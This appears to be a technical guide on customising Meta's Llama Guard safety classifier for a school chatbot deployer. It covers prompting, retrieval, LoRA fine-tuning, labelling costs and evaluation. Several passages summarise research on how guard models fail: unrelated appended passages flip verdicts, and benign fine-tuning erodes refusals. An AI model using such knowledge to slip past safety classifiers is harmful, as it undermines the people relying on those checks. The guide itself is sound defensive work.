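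Fernhill should start with the third row. Eleven of its 15 categories keep Meta's definitions, which the guard already learned in training. If Fernhill runs each category separately to get separate thresholds, each prompt needs only that category's 240 tokens of examples, but every run repeats the instructions and the conversation.

### Choosing the examples

Picking examples at random is easy but may achieve very little. *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested this on hateful messages that avoid openly hateful language, using general models such as Qwen2.5-7B. Examples selected for each message clearly improved detection, while random examples barely did.

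Random selection can also leave out whole kinds of violation. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) warns that this may bias a model towards some harms and against others. To avoid this, the paper's method converts each harmful text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then groups the embeddings into clusters and picks the text nearest the centre of each. Fernhill could sort its 50 development examples of bullying into two clusters, perhaps rumours and insults about appearance, and take one example from each.

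This method finds typical violations. Borderline cases are better left to teachers, who know which innocent messages look bad.

The mix of labels matters too, since four violations in a row might push the guard towards answering "unsafe". *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a study of personalised content filters built on general models, normally uses equal numbers of examples from each class. For its tests on messier real-world data, it also attaches a reason to each label. Fernhill could add "because it mocks a named pupil" to its first example, though this would make the prompt longer.

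All the examples must come from the development half of the test set. If a held-out message appears in the prompt with its label, the prompt already contains the answer when the guard is tested on that message. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which uses posts from the social network Bluesky, keeps its pool of examples separate from the posts it tests on.

### Order, wording and the effect of extra text

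The order of the examples may affect the verdict, as the order of the rules did for DynaGuard-8B in the test by Li, Zhao and Xiao. Fernhill can test its own prompt by running the development messages with the examples in five random orders. If the AUPRC ranged from 0.80 to 0.84 across those orders, a gain of 0.025 measured with a single order would mean little.

The wording of the examples needs a similar check. Fernhill can replace the haircut rhyme with a joke about someone's shoes and see whether recall on the other bullying messages drops. If the guard catches jokes about hair but starts to miss rumours, the examples have made it apply the rule too narrowly.

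Llama Guard's verdicts can change even when the added text has nothing to do with the policy. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) attached five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. The correct verdict was "unsafe" with or without the passages. Across three Llama Guard models and two general models from OpenAI, the verdict flipped in 10.9% of cases on average.

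Llama Guard 4 did worst, flipping its verdict in 24% of cases. About nine in ten of those flips were from right to wrong, which implies that it missed roughly 19 percentage points more of the harmful requests. When the five models judged chatbot replies, the average flip rate was 8.4%, and Llama Guard 4 was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards. A single passage was enough to cause many of the flips, and instructions on how to treat the extra context helped only slightly.

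She and colleagues put the passages in the content being judged, whereas few-shot examples go in the policy, so their rates don't carry over directly. Their results still give Fernhill a reason to run a control. It could fill the same space with labelled examples about an irrelevant subject, such as cookery, and compare the scores. If recall rises just as much with the cookery examples, the bullying examples have taught the guard nothing about bullying.

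### Retrieving examples for each message

A fixed set of four examples can't cover every form that bullying takes. Retrieval gets round this by keeping a large library of labelled examples and putting only the most relevant ones in each prompt:

1. Fernhill converts every example in its library into an embedding.
2. When a message arrives, the software converts that too, and finds the nearest violations and the nearest allowed messages.
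3. It writes these into the categories section, with their labels.
4. The guard judges the message, and the application reads the unsafe score as usual.

Chen and colleagues' *Class-RAG* system works in much the same way, using two violations and two allowed texts for each message. Its library began with 7,050 examples, and a larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote the explanations. The texts were prompts for image generators rather than conversations with a chatbot.

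The most relevant test for a deployer is the one in which the kind of content changed. On a collection called I2P++, the classifier had an AUPRC of only 0.229 with its original library. Chen and colleagues then added 1,691 examples from I2P++ and one other collection to the library, without retraining, and the AUPRC rose to 0.791. On the other collection, which was closer to the training data, it rose from 0.917 to 0.985.

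They also averaged the I2P++ results over the original prompts and eight disguised versions, with changes such as typing errors and split words.

| Examples added to the library | Average AUPRC on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The first 212 examples brought 60% of the total gain, which is encouraging for a small organisation. With the full library, two examples per prompt gave an average of 0.632, four gave 0.677 and eight gave 0.721. Four examples from the original library averaged 0.235, worse than the 0.303 with no examples, apparently because they were irrelevant.

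The jump to 0.791 probably overstates how much the method helps, though. All the unsafe texts in I2P++ came from one source, and all the safe ones were captions from COCO, a collection of photographs. A caption's nearest neighbours are likely to be other captions, all labelled "safe". A classifier could therefore score well by recognising where a text came from, without judging whether it was harmful.

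A bigger obstacle to using the result for Llama Guard is that Chen and colleagues trained their classifier to rely on retrieved examples, while Meta describes no such training for its published models. Fernhill would be using the retrieval method without the model trained for it.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The model's verdict changed to "unsafe" for 99.5% of the safe texts, but to "safe" for only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attributed the difference to Llama 3's safety training. If Llama Guard behaves similarly, examples will be better at making it stricter than at making it more lenient. Fernhill's Bullying examples would then be more likely to work than the ones meant to protect a history lesson about a Nazi poster. However, the reversal was an extreme test because it required the model to accept plainly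 harmful content, and a mild exception may be easier.

Retrieval also makes individual labels matter more. Chen and colleagues print a library example about a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel, which is labelled "unsafe" because surgery might glorify self-harm. A nearly identical sentence about a surgeon's confident hand is labelled "safe". A pupil's biology question could retrieve either one. In another printed case, a message about a clock tower had stray spaces inside its words, and the search returned examples about an old man and a dancer at a festival. Children's spelling mistakes could cause the same problem.

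The main practical advantage is speed. Chen and colleagues estimate that a library update takes effect within minutes or hours, while retraining takes days or weeks. If a new taunt spreads through a school on Monday, Fernhill can add it that afternoon. *CARO* (2026), which proposes training a model to generate its own comparisons, objects that retrieval can only draw on cases already in the library. The next new taunt will therefore have no close match until somebody reports it.

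Fernhill could start its library with the 400 development messages for its new and changed categories, after removing pupils' names. It also plans to set its thresholds on those messages, so when it tests a message, the search has to skip that message. Otherwise the nearest example would be the message itself, with its correct label.

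## Fine-tuning on the deployer's own labels

Suppose Fernhill has met the conditions for training. Its labels are consistent, but the guard still misses about half of the finished essays after several rewordings and some worked examples. Fine-tuning is the remaining option. Meta's staff suggested it to celmore25 for the rule about a bank's competitors.

### The ToxicChat experiment

Llama Guard may need fewer labels than a general model would. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the first version of Llama Guard and its base model, Llama 2 7B, on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data. With 20% of the data, or around 1,000 examples, Llama Guard scored about as well as Llama 2 7B did with all of it.

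Part of Llama Guard's head start over Llama 2 7B is just that it had already been trained on the output format. Before any ToxicChat training, Llama 2 7B gave malformed answers instead of "safe" or "unsafe", so Inan and colleagues set its AUPRC to zero. Llama Guard had also been trained to compare a message with a list of rules. Its training data included many insults and threats labelled under Meta's own categories, so for those, fine-tuning only had to adjust a boundary the model had already learned.

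Set Work should benefit from the format and the practice, but much less from Llama Guard's training on harmful content, because a finished essay on *Macbeth* doesn't resemble anything Meta labelled unsafe. Fernhill will probably need more examples for Set Work than for Bullying.

Inan and colleagues report only ToxicChat scores for the fine-tuned models. They don't show how well those models still enforced Meta's six categories, which a deployer would need to know before replacing the original Llama Guard.

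Fernhill can use the same design to decide when to stop labelling. It trains on 20%, 50% and 100% of its examples and compares recall on the development set at the same false-alarm rate. If recall is still rising between 50% and 100%, more labels will probably help. If it has levelled off, the money is better spent on reading the model's errors.

### How large a training run needs to be

For the original Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from Anthropic's human preference data on harmlessness. An internal Llama model wrote the replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labeled each message and each reply with a verdict and a category. Of the 13,997 message-reply pairs, about 10,500 went into training and 3,500 into testing.

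The training updated all the model's weights and ran on a single machine with eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. It took 500 steps, about one pass through the data, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Roblox's guard is a much larger project. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on more than 384,000 examples covering many taxonomies, also on eight A100s. The 2023 run is the closer comparison because Fernhill needs to add only one category to a guard that already works, but even that run was a bigger task, since it taught six categories from scratch.

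### Collecting and labelling the conversations

Fernhill can't rely on pilot logs alone for violations. If 2% of its chatbot's replies were finished homework, finding 500 would mean reading about 25,000 replies. Generating violations is quicker. A teacher supplies a set question, and the chatbot answers it twice, once told to complete the work and once told to give only hints. Each question yields a likely violation and a hard negative on the same subject. People still have to label both, because a chatbot told to give hints will sometimes write the whole essay.

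Fernhill should split the data by question rather than by reply, so that both replies go into the same set. If the finished *Macbeth* essay is in the training set and the hints for it are in the test set, the guard will already have been trained on the question, and its test score will be too high.

Meta's *Developer use guide resources* recommends that labelling instructions include plenty of examples, name the policy categories, and specify which sources labellers may and may not use. It also suggests two or three reviews per item. Meta wrote this advice for developers training chatbots, but it applies equally well to guard models.

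Public datasets can supply violating examples for the older categories, if people check the labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets and found that mapping their labels directly onto a new taxonomy added noise. Several language models relabelled the data instead, and people judged the 12,327 items still in dispute.

Fernhill could save time in the same way, but it should also check a sample of the items the models agree on. Most language models would treat a finished essay as a helpful answer, so they could all make the same mistake about Set Work.

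Category labels can cost less than safe/unsafe verdicts. *GLiGuard* (2026) started with items that people had already labelled safe or unsafe, and used GPT-4.1 to assign one of 14 harm categories to each unsafe item.

### Turning labels into training examples

Each training example should contain the complete prompt that the guard will receive in use, followed by the correct answer. Anyscale's *Bring any Hugging Face model* shows an example for Llama Guard 2 that contains 13 categories with lists of forbidden and allowed content, a message asking how to hot-wire a car, and the answer "unsafe" with the code O3.

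Anyscale's tool normally adds its own chat markers to each example. Because Llama Guard 2 has an unusual format, Anyscale turns this off in its guide and puts the finished prompt in the data. It also tells developers to use exactly the same format when they run the trained model. The guide's two sample configurations end the answer with different markers, so developers need to check that the tokenizer treats the one they choose as a special token. Otherwise, the guard will learn to write it out as ordinary text. Anyscale is phasing out the tool, but the same points apply to other training software.

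Fernhill should store the names of the categories each message violates, and produce the answer only after it has built the category list for that example. This short function does so:

```python
def correct_answer(violated, listed):
    codes = [code for name, code in listed.items() if name in violated]
    if codes:
        return "unsafe\n" + ",".join(codes)
    return "safe"
```

`violated` holds the category names from the labellers, and `listed` maps each category name in the prompt to its code. The function gives the right answer when Fernhill drops categories or shuffles their codes, as Meta did in the original training. It also handles content that violates more than one category. An essay full of racial slurs violates both Set Work and Hate, so if the prompt omits Set Work, the answer is still "unsafe", with the code for Hate.

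Inan and colleagues don't report what share of their examples they altered. Fernhill could start by altering the category list in half of its examples, then check on the development set whether the guard still stops flagging a category when it is deleted from the list.

Fernhill can also go further than Meta did by varying the descriptions. Inan and colleagues note that a deployer can train the guard on several taxonomies and choose between them at run time. Fernhill could include its lesson about a Nazi poster twice, once under Meta's description of Hate with the answer "unsafe" and once under its own description with the answer "safe". Because the lesson is the same in both examples, the guard can answer both correctly only by using the description.

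### Meta's notebook and formatting script

Meta's card for Llama Guard 3 1B links to a customisation notebook that covers fine-tuning. The notebook's title also lists taxonomy customisation, prompting with and without examples, and evaluation. When balaji-29 asked for documentation in *How to Finetune the model with my own data*, the reply pointed to the notebook's folder in Meta's original repository, llama-recipes.

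The notebook's title doesn't mention collecting labels, checking agreement between labellers, retesting old categories or serving the trained model, so a deployer should plan those steps separately. The notebook is for Llama Guard 3, so Fernhill has to use Meta's version 4 template in its training data instead.

The repository also has code for formatting ToxicChat as training data. A copy of Meta's script on Hugging Face, altered by another user, has the category descriptions turned off, along with the settings for dropping categories and shuffling their codes. It is unclear which of these choices were Meta's. A guard trained this way gets the same list of category names in every example and can learn to ignore it, so it is worth reading such code before running it.

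The copy also gives every unsafe example the same category code and includes the whole prompt in the text the model learns to predict. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has five, 99.5% of the training targets are text the guard will never have to write. Most training libraries let a developer exclude the prompt from the targets, so that the model learns to predict only the verdict and codes.

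### Training all the weights or an adapter

A LoRA adapter leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the adapter's rank. The factor α scales the adapter's effect. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in W. A rank-8 adapter on all the main matrices of Llama Guard 3 8B has about 21 million weights, or 0.26% of the model, and takes up about 42 MB.

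LoRA and QLoRA save enough memory to change what hardware a deployer needs. Training all the weights commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 192 GB for Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. Tunix's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Llama 3.1-8B with LoRA/QLoRA on NVIDIA GPUs* recommends at least 24 GB of GPU memory for LoRA on an 8B model. For QLoRA, which stores the fixed weights in four bits each, 16 GB is enough. Llama Guard 4's weights take up 24 GB at normal precision before training starts, so Fernhill needs either a GPU with more than 24 GB or QLoRA.

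Fernhill should begin with an adapter, which it can detach to restore the original guard exactly if a problem appears after release. While attached, however, the adapter can affect the guard's answer to any message, including those unrelated to homework.

### A labelling budget for Set Work

Meta's category counts give a rough idea of how many violations to collect. The AUPRC figures are for user messages, with each category scored against everything else.

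| Category in the first Llama Guard | Labelled messages | Approximate number in training | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harm | 89 | 67 | 0.842 |
| Guns and Illegal Weapons | 166 | 125 | 0.798 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 212 | 0.692 |
| Controlled Substances | 566 | 425 | 0.944 |
| Violence and Hate | 1,750 | 1,313 | 0.857 |
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 2,936 | 0.927 |

More training examples don't reliably produce a better score here. Self-Harm scored higher than Sexual Content with a third of the data, probably because some categories have clearer boundaries than others. Still, about 400 examples were enough for a very good result on Controlled Substances, so 500 is a sensible first target for Set Work.

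Fernhill also wants 150 new violations for testing. Added to the 50 it already holds out, these would bring the total to 200 and reduce the margin of error on a recall of 80% from ±11 percentage points to about ±6. To protect the older categories, Fernhill adds 50 training examples and 50 test examples for each of ten unchanged categories. It leaves out the eleventh, Child Sexual Exploitation, for the same legal reasons that apply to its test set.

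The budget assumes that two people label each new reply and that the 10% they disagree on go to a third person. For the older categories, one person checks each public label and a second looks at the 15% that seem wrong. Each label takes a minute because replies are longer than pupils' messages.

| Items | Training | Testing | Labels | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished answers to set work | 500 | 150 | 1,365 | 23 |
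| Permitted help with the same questions | 500 | 150 | 1,365 | 23 |
| Ordinary replies from the pilot | 500 | Already held out | 1,050 | 18 |
| Violations of ten older categories | 500 | 500 | 1,150 | 19 |
| Total | 2,000 | 800 | 4,930 | about 82 |

Collecting 650 set questions at a minute each adds 11 hours, bringing the total to 93 hours, or about $2,800 at $30 an hour. Training should take no more than a few hours on one large GPU, so nearly all of the cost is people's time.

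Fernhill could spend less on a first round by labelling 200 questions and running the comparison at 20%, 50% and 100% before paying for the rest. If the labellers disagree on 30% of the replies instead of 10%, Fernhill will also learn early that its rule is unclear.

### Losing the older categories

Training a model on something new can overwrite what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They trained adapters for three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful content. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its answers for words that indicate a refusal.

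| Guard | Refused before training | Refused after | Refused after training with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B (IBM) | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |

After training, all of Granite Guardian's answers were too unclear to count as either refusing or complying. The training took only three passes through the data, so a deployer could do this much damage in one afternoon.

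However, Alpaca teaches a model to answer questions rather than classify them. Fernhill's examples all end in a verdict, so they should do less damage. We can also learn almost nothing about Llama Guard from the refusal test. The model's apparent improvement was a change from one prompt to three, and the test checks for refusals, whereas Llama Guard is meant to write "unsafe". Before any training, 90% of its answers already counted as ambiguous.

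Hossain and colleagues also measured how well each model's internal activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, relative to the spread within each group. For Llama Guard 3, this score fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The drop suggests some real loss, but it can't be used to estimate how many more violations the guard would miss.

The figures are clearest for WildGuard. Its attack success rate on four public collections of harmful prompts rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after the Alpaca training. With the safeguard, the rate was 3.6%, lower than before training. The safeguard penalizes changes during training to the internal features that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, using a small set of both kinds as a reference.

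Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, ran a more realistic test by updating guards repeatedly as new kinds of jailbreak appeared, then retesting them on the kinds of prompt they had originally learned. Llama Guard 8B finished with a median F1 of 80%. AdaptiveGuard, a classifier with only 137 million parameters that they built for such updates, finished with 85%, and its score varied by only 0.4% across the updates. The 80% is Llama Guard's final score, so it doesn't show how much performance the model lost.

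Forgetting can also be gradual. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trained a guard classifier in two phases and tested it on seven datasets after each stage of the second phase. Between the first and fifth passes through the data, F1 rose from 0.892 to 0.930 on one dataset but fell from 0.986 to 0.978 on personal information and from 0.303 to 0.287 on toxic content. The average was highest after the third pass, so a developer who kept the last version would have had a slightly worse classifier.

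None of these studies fine-tuned Llama Guard on a deployer's own moderation labels and then retested each of Meta's categories. Fernhill has to measure the loss itself. The same study uses a simple formula for it:

relative change = (F1 after training − F1 before) / F1 before × 100%

A deployer has to find or create data for the retest. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) notes that Meta has released no test set for Llama Guard and that no public benchmark matches its taxonomy. The researchers generated about 2,300 examples, 229 to 491 per category, and kept those on which at least two of three language models agreed with the intended labels.

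Fernhill can use its 500 test messages from older categories for a paired comparison of the guard before and after training. Suppose the original guard catches 400 of them. After training, the guard misses 14 of those 400 but catches 4 that it used to miss. Recall falls from 80% to 78%, a relative change of −2.5%. If training had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time, so the loss is probably real. Fernhill should also check which categories the 14 new misses fall in, because a drop spread over ten categories may be tolerable, but 14 new misses in Suicide and Self-Harm would not be.

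The safest protection is to keep using the original guard. Fernhill can run the original with the other 14 categories and the adapted version with Set Work alone, and block a reply if either flags it. Fernhill already runs Set Work separately, so this adds no runs. Forgetting then matters much less, because the original guard still checks for other violations, such as bomb recipes. Fernhill also no longer needs most of the 1,000 older violations, but it should keep some in training with the answer "safe" so that the adapter doesn't learn to flag every kind of harm as a Set Work violation.

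### Other ways that training goes wrong

A random sample of traffic contains too few violations for the guard to learn from. If 1% of messages are violations, a sample of 2,000 contains only 20. Fernhill avoids this by using violations for half of its training examples, but that creates a different problem.

A guard trained on an even mixture learns to expect violations half the time, so it will block too much in ordinary use. If its scores were accurate for the training mixture, Fernhill could correct them for real traffic:

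real odds = score odds × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − τ) / τ]

Here π is the share of violations in real traffic, and τ is their share in the training data. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1. With π at 1% and τ at 50%, the odds in real traffic are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The score would have to reach 0.99 before a violation was as likely as not. After training, Fernhill therefore has to set a new threshold on the ordinary replies in its development set.

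Hard negatives also help prevent over-blocking. A particular risk for Set Work is that the guard could learn to flag any long reply, because finished essays are longer than hints. Fernhill should include some long explanations that are allowed and some short worksheet answers that are not.

Labels that contradict the written policy are harder to notice. Suppose the description forbids "a complete answer", but the teachers also mark essays with a missing conclusion as violations. The guard will learn to flag those essays under a description that appears to allow them. It may still get an excellent test score, because the same teachers labelled the test set. The problem appears later, when someone edits the description and the guard's decisions don't change. Before training, Fernhill should give a sample of the labels to someone who has only the written rule and ask which labels don't follow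 from it.

### Synthetic labels

A language model can write and label examples much more cheaply than teachers can. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) trained small models on such data, starting from only a written rule and a few unlabelled examples. Two of its four tasks were company rules from DynaBench, where Llama Guard 3 did badly. One rule concerned users who repeat the same message three times, and the other forbade disclosing the GPS location of individual employees.

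The method first lists the ways cases can vary, then generates examples near the rule's boundary. For each example, one model defends the proposed label and a panel of other models judges it. If the judges don't all accept the label, the generator uses their objections to revise the example. The system discards examples that keep failing.

This table gives accuracy on test sets that people had written or labelled, with 112 to 200 items in each.

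| Model | Repeated messages | Employee locations | Research plans | Health rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B before training | 48% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen 14B after training | 93% | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen 3B after training | 92% | 80% | 87% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |

The gains are large, and they came on rules that resemble Fernhill's homework rule more than hate speech. These gains are the best sign that fine-tuning can succeed where prompting fails. But none of these models was Llama Guard, and each learned a single rule, so the results don't show how fine-tuning affects a guard's existing categories.

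One printed example shows how a generated label can hide a gap in the policy. A customer asks whether adding legs to a bet increases the payout, then whether it decreases the payout, then whether removing legs does. The generator labelled these as three different questions. A judge objected that the customer was asking the same thing each time, and the generator rewrote the conversation to remove the ambiguity. A deployer might prefer to keep the original conversation and ask the policy's owner how to label it, because real customers will produce the same ambiguity.

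The greater risk is that the guard learns another model's judgement instead of the deployer's. A synthetic test set won't reveal this, because its labels reflect the same judgement. After training, Qwen 14B scored 98% on synthetic health examples but 85% on the human set. The synthetic examples may be easier, since GPT-4.1 scored 97% and 85% on the same two sets without training. Either way, Fernhill would overestimate its guard's accuracy if it tested only on synthetic data. It can generate extra training examples, but teachers should label everything in the test set.

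### Serving the adapter

One way for Fernhill to use a trained adapter is to merge it, which means adding B × A to the original weights and saving the result as a new model. A merged model needs no special software and runs as fast as the original, but for version 4 it is another 24 GB file. If Fernhill trained with four-bit weights and merges into the full-precision ones, the scores may change slightly, so it should rerun the tests on the merged model.

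The deployer can also keep the adapter separate. Some serving software loads the original model once and applies a small adapter only to the requests that specify it. This suits Fernhill's plan, because the same copy of Llama Guard can check the 14 other categories without the adapter and the Set Work category with it. A company with several products could keep one adapter for each.

Deployers without GPUs can use hosted services. Fireworks AI offers LoRA training and deployment for Llama Guard 2 (*Llama Guard v2 8B*), but that model is two generations old. A deployer should confirm that a host supports the version it wants, accepts a complete custom prompt and returns token probabilities.

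Fernhill should save the exact base model, prompt template, category list and threshold with each adapter. The adapter's test scores apply only to that combination.

### When the policy or the base model changes

Some policy changes need no training, while others make part of the labelled data wrong.

| Change | What Fernhill has to redo |
|---|---|
| Clearer wording, with the same boundary | Rerun the tests |
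| A different boundary, such as allowing finished answers to practice questions | Relabel the affected examples, retrain, retest and reset the threshold |
| A category dropped | Delete it from the prompt and test that the guard no longer enforces it |
| A category added | Collect labels, retrain, retest everything and set a threshold |
| A new version of Llama Guard | Rebuild the prompts, train a new adapter, retest and reset all thresholds |

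A changed boundary is the most dangerous case because the old labels still look valid. If Fernhill decides to allow finished answers to practice questions, every such answer in the training data will have the wrong label. If Fernhill has recorded the reason for each label, such as "completes a set essay" or "completes a practice question", it can find the affected examples without rereading all 1,300 homework replies.

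Fernhill can't reuse an adapter with a new version of Llama Guard, because an adapter is a set of corrections to particular weights. The matrices in the 12-billion-parameter version 4 differ in size from those in the 8-billion-parameter version 3, and even if the sizes matched, the weights would have different values. Fernhill can reuse its labelled conversations if it stored them as plain text with category names, rather than as finished prompts with one version's markers and codes. Before training a new adapter, Fernhill should test the new version with the prompt alone, since that may now be good enough.

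## What derivative models on Hugging Face show about practice

Some developers adapt Llama Guard and publish the resulting guards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload a model. NVIDIA explains in detail the categories, labels and tests behind its two Aegis guards. Other uploaders don't even name the policy their guard enforces.

### How the hub records where a model came from

A derivative model starts from another model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if its maker trained those weights further, compressed them or merged them with others. Reusing only the architecture or code doesn't count. By this definition, Llama Guard 3 8B is a derivative of Llama 3.1. Fernhill's edited category list doesn't create a derivative because it leaves the weights unchanged.

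Each upload has a model card, a description page with a header that software can read. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders can name the original model in a header field called `base_model`. The hub then infers which of four relations the upload has to that model, unless the uploader sets it.

| Relation | What the maker did | What a deployer downloads | Effect on what the guard flags |
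|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trained the weights further | A complete model | Can be large |
| Adapter | Trained a small set of added weights | The adapter and the original model | Can be large |
| Merge | Combined the weights of two or more models | A complete model | Hard to predict |
| Quantized | Stored each weight in fewer bits | A smaller complete model | Small, if it goes well |

Quantized models are compressed copies. Storing Llama Guard 4's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink them from 24 GB to about 6 GB. A merge on the hub combines two or more models. If Fernhill merged its Set Work adapter into the original weights and uploaded the result, that would be a fine-tune, because only one original model went into it.

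Many uploaders leave the base model field empty. An old, undated snapshot of librarian-bots' *Base model explorer* shows a base model for 336,632 of about 887,000 models, or 38%. By June 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 2,977,069 models.

Even when a derivative's base-model field is filled in, it can point to something other than Meta's upload. TheBloke's *LlamaGuard-7B-GGUF* names a community re-upload of the first Llama Guard as its base, so a search for derivatives of Meta's own upload would miss it. RedHatAI tested its compressed Llama Guard 4 on many datasets, but the model's card shows a warning that the header is empty or missing, so the hub has no declared base model to link it to.

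Any count of Llama Guard derivatives is a minimum and needs a date. The page for tensorblock's *Llama Guard 3 8B GGUF* shows a count of 15 quantized models, but it is undated, and the count depends on which base model each uploader named. Deployers can make their own dated count through Hugging Face's public API, which provides each model's tags, creation date and downloads, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes.

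### What uploaders change

Eleven uploads made from Llama Guard illustrate the range. They are not a random sample, so their proportions can't stand for the whole hub.

- Four are adapters: NVIDIA's two Aegis guards, one adapter for Llama Guard 3 8B and one for Llama Guard 3 1B.
- Five are compressed copies: the three by TheBloke, RedHatAI and tensorblock, tengsnake's *Llama Guard 4 12B NVFP4*, and *Llama-Guard-3-8B GGUF Models*.
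- One is a conversion by VincentGOURBIN, in *VincentGOURBIN/Llama-Guard-3-8B*, to the format of MLX, Apple's machine-learning library.
- One is a plain re-upload of Llama Guard 4, which Hugging Face hosts under the account name project-free-llama.

Only the four adapters could enforce a new policy. The other seven uploads make Meta's model easier to run or obtain. All four trained models are adapters, which is unsurprising because *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that developers who adapt Llama 3 overwhelmingly choose them over full fine-tuning.

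Compression can still change individual verdicts. RedHatAI compared its 4-bit copy of Llama Guard 4 with the original on public safety datasets. On AART, F1 fell from 0.874 to 0.865 and recall from 77.6% to 76.1%. On a set of harmful requests from AdvBench, F1 rose from 0.964 to 0.968. These differences are small, but the datasets cover familiar harms. More verdicts could change if many of Fernhill's bullying messages score close to its threshold, so Fernhill should rerun its own tests on any compressed copy.

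Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises uploaders to link a compressed copy to its original and to document any difference in performance. RedHatAI tested its compressed copy for such differences but did not link it to the original.

Some of the sample code would confuse a new user because it appears to be standard code for chat models. The example on tengsnake's page asks the guard for the capital of France, and the one on the project-free-llama page asks for a one-sentence description of the Statue of Liberty. A guard should answer both with "safe", so a developer who expected "Paris" might think the download was broken.

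### NVIDIA's Aegis data

NVIDIA's Aegis project is the best-documented case of an organisation training Llama Guard on its own policy. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024, *AEGIS*) wanted finer distinctions than the first Llama Guard made. NVIDIA's policy has 13 main categories and nine rarer ones, such as fraud and malware. It separates violence from hate, and sexual content involving minors from other sexual content, and adds Profanity and Threat from the Perspective API.

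The prompts came from the same Anthropic collection that Meta had used for Llama Guard, and the open-weight model Mistral generated the replies. Twelve annotators labelled the conversations, with at least three labels for each, and agreed about 74% of the time. Quality checkers audited 10–15% of every batch. The dataset had reached 26,541 examples when the paper came out, but the guards were trained on an earlier portion of 11,000.

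Some categories have very few examples. The dataset has 2,979 examples of criminal planning but only 91 of threats and 66 of sexual content involving minors. If the 11,000 examples used to train the guards had the same mix, about 27 of them were in that last category.

The team trained LoRA adapters on the first Llama Guard and kept Meta's prompt format, replacing only the categories and guidelines.

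### Two guards for ambiguous content

Annotators marked about 13% of the data "Needs Caution", a label for conversations they found ambiguous. Fernhill's teachers would need a label like this for "You're dead when I see you after maths", which could be a threat or a joke between friends.

NVIDIA trained two guards on the same examples, counting the "Needs Caution" label as unsafe for the Defensive guard and safe for the Permissive guard.

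Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues compared both Aegis guards with the unmodified Llama Guard on three datasets. Neither Aegis guard had been trained on OpenAI's moderation data or ToxicChat.

| Test set | Measure | Unmodified Llama Guard | Permissive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation data | AUPRC | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.844 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | F1 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
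| ToxicChat | AUPRC | 0.664 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| ToxicChat | F1 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| NVIDIA's test set | AUPRC | 0.930 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| NVIDIA's test set | F1 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

On NVIDIA's own test set, the Defensive guard scored an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for the unmodified model, but its AUPRC was only 0.011 higher. The unmodified model therefore already ranked violations above allowed content almost as well. Its low F1 probably came from missing violations at its usual threshold, because a guard that flagged every item would have scored at least 0.69. Lowering the threshold might have achieved much of the F1 gain without any training, but the comparison doesn't include that option.

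The comparison also gave the unmodified model Meta's six categories and the Aegis guards NVIDIA's, so some of the improvement could come from the new category list in the prompt rather than from fine-tuning. A fairer baseline would give the unmodified model NVIDIA's list and a threshold tuned on a separate development set.

The gap between the two Aegis guards is hard to interpret because either guard can lose 0.10 in F1 by following its own policy on ambiguous items. NVIDIA's test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 marked "Needs Caution". The Permissive guard treats the ambiguous items as safe, so if the scoring counts them as unsafe, a perfect Permissive guard would catch 639 of 787 violations with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.90. The Defensive guard treats them as unsafe, so a perfect one would also score 0.90 if the scoring counted them as safe.

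On OpenAI's data, the Defensive guard's F1 fell to 0.68 while its AUPRC barely changed, as one would expect if the guard had become stricter but still ranked messages about as well as before. For a deployer, choosing between the two guards is therefore much like choosing a threshold, though the training may also affect which ambiguous messages score highest.

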